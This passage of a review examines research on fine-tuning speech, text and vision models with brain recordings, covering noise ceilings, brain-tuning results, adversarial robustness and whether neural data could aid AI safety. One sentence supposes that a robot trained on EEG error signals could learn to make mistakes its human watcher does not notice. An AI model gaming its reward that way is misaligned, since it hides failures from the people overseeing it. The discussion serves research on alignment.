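| fMRI | 3.2–7.0 | Special rooms, technicians and coolant for the magnet |
| EEG | 1.3, or 16.9 if the person looks at flickering targets | Weak, blurred signal |
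| Electrodes implanted in the brain | 6.6–13.3 | Surgery |

Single fMRI recordings are very noisy. *Fine-tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG* (Vaidya, Antonello and Huth, 2026) estimated a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.139 from ten recordings of each person hearing the same story. That implies a noise ceiling of about 0.35 for a single recording.

Even this estimate may be too high. The method treats the average of the ten recordings as signal, though that average still contains a tenth of the noise variance. Without a correction, pure noise would score 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11, close to the 0.114 measured for the faster half of the frequency range. If the estimate is uncorrected, the true ratio is about 0.025 and the ceiling about 0.16. Some voxels are much more reliable than average, so researchers usually discard the worst ones before training.

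### Brain-tuning a speech model

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, fine-tuned three speech models of about 90 million parameters each. The procedure, which they call brain-tuning, works as follows:

1. Take fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to 27 stories, or 6.4 hours of audio.
2. Keep the voxels with an estimated noise ceiling above 0.4. This leaves 30,000 to 50,000 per person, mostly in language areas.
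3. Give the model 16 seconds of audio, average its outputs, and add a linear layer that predicts the activity of every voxel, allowing for the delay in blood flow.
4. Adjust the model and the new layer to reduce the squared error of these predictions. Do this separately for each person's recordings.
5. Test the model's features on other tasks, such as recognising spoken commands.

They also trained models on several other targets, to find out where any gain came from.

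| Training target | Result on language tasks |
|---|---|
| Matching recordings | Better than the original model on every task except emotion recognition |
| Recordings shuffled in blocks | Generally worse than the original |
| The same audio, without recordings | About the same as the original |
| Features of a larger speech model | As good as the original or better, but usually below brain-tuning |
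| Features of Llama 2, a text model | Slightly better than brain-tuning on the two tasks where brain-tuning helped most |

Regularisation doesn't explain the gain, since training on the wrong recordings in the shuffled-target control made the models worse. Extra exposure to the stories doesn't explain it either, so the recordings contained useful information about the audio.

The last row leaves open whether that information had to come from a brain. Llama 2's features are also a response to the story, but they contain no measurement noise and can be computed for any amount of text. The recordings helped on a wider range of tasks, though, while features from text models improved only two, identifying the speech sounds in a clip and telling which of three types of test sentence it contained. Moussa and colleagues take the recordings' gains on these two tasks as evidence of better semantic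 understanding, because text features help too, but neither task directly tests a model's understanding of what someone said.

The gains grew with more recordings and shrank with larger models. A brain-tuned model with 90 million parameters performed almost as well as an untuned one with 320 million, so brain-tuning may partly make up for small size. It is unclear how much of the gain would remain for a model hundreds of times larger.

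### Less data from each new person

Training a separate model for each person keeps the noise in one person's recordings from averaging out against the noise in another's. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, therefore trained one model on three people with about 16 hours of recordings each. They mapped the three brains onto a common surface, used one prediction layer for all of them, and updated the model on each person's response in turn, which worked better than averaging the responses first.

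The reported fivefold cut in the data needed from a new person applies to predicting that person's brain activity. To make these predictions, researchers keep the speech model fixed and fit a linear map from its features to the person's recordings. With a fifth of the recordings, the brain-tuned model predicted as well as the original model did with all of them. With all the recordings, its predictions were up to 50% better than the original's. A model tuned on only one person needed about two-fifths of a new person's recordings to match the original.

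This result is useful for neuroscience, but the benefit for AI is less clear. On the two language tasks tested, the jointly tuned model improved with more data until it matched a model tuned on Llama 2's features. Tuning with the recordings was better for predicting brain activity, where tuning on Llama 2's features levelled off at a lower score. The follow-up did not include a shuffled-recording control.

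### From slow scans to fast electrodes

Vaidya and colleagues tested whether what a model learns from fMRI carries over to a different kind of recording. They tuned a speech model on 18 to 20 hours of fMRI from each of three people, then used its features to predict ECoG recordings from nine other patients who had listened to a 30-minute podcast.

Predictions improved even though the fMRI images came every two seconds and the electrode signal had 20 values per second. The power of the prediction error fell by 1.16% for slow changes that fMRI can follow and by 0.60% for faster ones. Halving the time resolution to one image every four seconds made no significant difference. More fMRI data improved predictions at 176 of the 219 electrodes that responded well to speech.

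The noise in a scanner is unrelated to the noise in electrodes on other people's brains, so the model must have learned something real about how people process speech. However, Vaidya and colleagues compared the tuned model only with the original, not with models tuned on shuffled recordings or on a text model's features. They note that training on speech sounds or word meanings can also make a model's features more brain-like. They measured only how well the model predicted brain activity.

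### Text models

Text models already learn a great deal about meaning from their training data, so they have less to gain. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, using fMRI from people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or a set of true stories. They kept each model's usual word-prediction objective and added the recordings as an auxiliary objective in three ways:

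| Version | Recordings | Auxiliary objective |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-tuned | Matching | Predict the recordings |
| Brain-misaligned | Matching | Remove features that predict the recordings |
| Control | Shuffled | Remove features that predict the recordings |

They then fitted small classifiers to each model's features on more than 200 language datasets. The misaligned models did worse than the controls overall, although the results for GPT-2 were weaker and less consistent. Because the two versions differed only in how text was paired with recordings, the comparison shows that features which predict brain activity are also useful for language. This is not very surprising, since a reader's brain activity depends on the words, and removing the features that predict it is likely to remove information about the words too.

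The brain-tuned models beat the controls in every setting. This comparison is harder to interpret because the two versions differ in both the pairing and the objective. A better control would be a model trained to predict shuffled recordings. The brain-tuned models beat the original models in most but not all settings, so the practical gain is uncertain.

*Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models* (Negi, Oota and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to recordings of bilingual people reading stories. *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026) applies brain guidance to reasoning.

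### Vision models and robustness

The best evidence on a safety-related outcome comes from image classifiers. An adversarial attack makes tiny changes to an image that people barely notice but that cause a classifier to mislabel it. People and monkeys are much less sensitive to such changes, so several groups have used neural recordings to regularise classifiers. Mineault and colleagues list the gains in accuracy over ordinary training:

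| Recordings | How the classifier used them | Test | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 neurons, mouse | Matched how similarly the neurons respond to different images | Random noise | 12.9–22.5% |
| 188 neurons, monkey | Matched the neurons' responses as a group | Adversarial attacks | 9.6–20.9% |
| 102 neurons, monkey | Added a first stage modelled on the visual cortex | Strong adversarial attacks | 18.1–37.1% |
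| 458 neurons, monkey | Predicted the responses as an auxiliary objective | Distorted images | 9.0% |

These gains are large, but ordinary training is a weak baseline. The standard defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set. The roadmap's summary also lists no controls with shuffled recordings.

Mineault and colleagues ran a simulation to compare two defences, matching brain activity and adversarial training. A robust network took the place of the brain, and a second network learned to match its internal activity as well as its labels. With the smallest training set, accuracy under attack was 45% with labels alone, 62% with matched activity and 68% with adversarial training. Combining the two defences improved accuracy by at most one percentage point over adversarial training alone.

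They then added noise to the activity in a similar simulation with photographs. The benefit shrank and eventually disappeared, which is a serious problem for a method that relies on noisy recordings. They suggest first training a model to predict the neurons' responses, then using its cleaner predictions as the target.

### Gaze, clicks and error signals

Some other measurements of people are much cheaper than a brain scan. In one experiment that the roadmap describes, people clicked on the parts of an image that mattered for recognising it, and a classifier learned to focus on the same parts. It then relied less on brittle details and resisted adversarial attacks better. Researchers have also trained vision models on eye movements and on judgements of which images look most alike. Any robustness gain from neural data should therefore be larger than the gains from these methods, as well as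 larger than the gain from a shuffled control.

Eye movements could also help a reward model if readers linger on the words that determine their rating. The right control would swap the eye movements of different people who read the same response, to test whether an individual's gaze adds information beyond the text. Gaze data that another model generates from the text can't contain anything new about the reader, although it may still be a helpful feature. Better prediction of ratings would not by itself improve alignment, because gaze may only help a model predict the same biased approval more accurately.

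EEG can provide a reward more directly. When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a brief change in voltage called an error-related potential. A person can watch a robot while a decoder checks the person's EEG for this response, and the robot gets a reward whenever the decoder doesn't detect one. Suppose the decoder detects 70% of the robot's mistakes but raises a false alarm on 20% of its correct moves. The robot is then rewarded for 80% of correct moves and 30% of mistakes, so *J*, the difference between the two rates, is 0.5. By the earlier formula, learning still goes in the right direction, at roughly half speed.

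If the same person could press a button with 95% accuracy, *J* would be 0.9. EEG is therefore attractive mainly when pressing a button is too slow, too tiring or impossible. EEG also can't detect mistakes the watcher doesn't notice, and a robot could learn to make such mistakes.

### Could brain data make AI safer?

Proponents hope that brain data will help models learn human values as well as human perception. Karpov, Cho and colleagues tested this in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024), using fMRI recordings from people who read short scenarios and rated how moral the actions were. They fine-tuned four text models on labelled questions from ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, with and without the recordings.

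| Model | Average accuracy, ETHICS only | Average accuracy, ETHICS and fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% |

Accuracy varied so much between runs that these differences mean little, and Karpov and colleagues concluded that the recordings did not help. But the tuned models didn't become significantly better at predicting brain activity either, so they may have learned almost nothing from the recordings. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the idea that brain recordings can help. Even a positive result would have shown only that the recordings help models answer moral questions correctly, which is different from behaving well.

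Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet clearly shown a benefit from brain-tuning directly relevant to AI safety. They attribute this partly to small datasets, and recommend recording a few people for tens or ideally hundreds of hours each. They suggest recording people playing complex games that involve cooperation and ethical choices, because most existing recordings are of people looking at pictures or following stories. Those recordings mainly reflect perception and comprehension, so more hours of them would not necessarily reveal much about values.

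A sceptic can also reply that models can become more brain-like without brain data. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023) reports that fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on ordinary datasets about social situations and the physical world improved its predictions of brain activity. *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023), a survey, describes a similar effect from training models to follow instructions. Human brains are also an imperfect template for safety, since people deceive, hold grudges and favour their own group. The roadmap acknowledges this and proposes copying only selected properties, but brain recordings don't come with labels showing which properties are good.

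Before anyone collects large datasets, Mineault and colleagues want evidence that neural data adds something to behavioural data. It could do so by providing more information per dollar. Suppose an hour of scanning costs $500 and an hour of a person's work costs $20 (both prices are invented). Then fMRI at 7 bits per second provides about 50 bits per dollar, while behaviour at 10 bits per second provides 1,800. Scanning would have to become about 36 times cheaper to match behaviour. This comparison is rough, because a decoding rate measures how fast a computer can identify what someone sees or means, not how much a model can learn from the recording.

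Brain recordings could also help by capturing information that behaviour doesn't reveal, such as whether someone is sincere. This is the stronger case for brain data, but the decoder would need training examples for which researchers already know the answer, such as recordings of volunteers asked to lie. If brain activity during these lies differs from activity during real deception, the decoder will make systematic errors.
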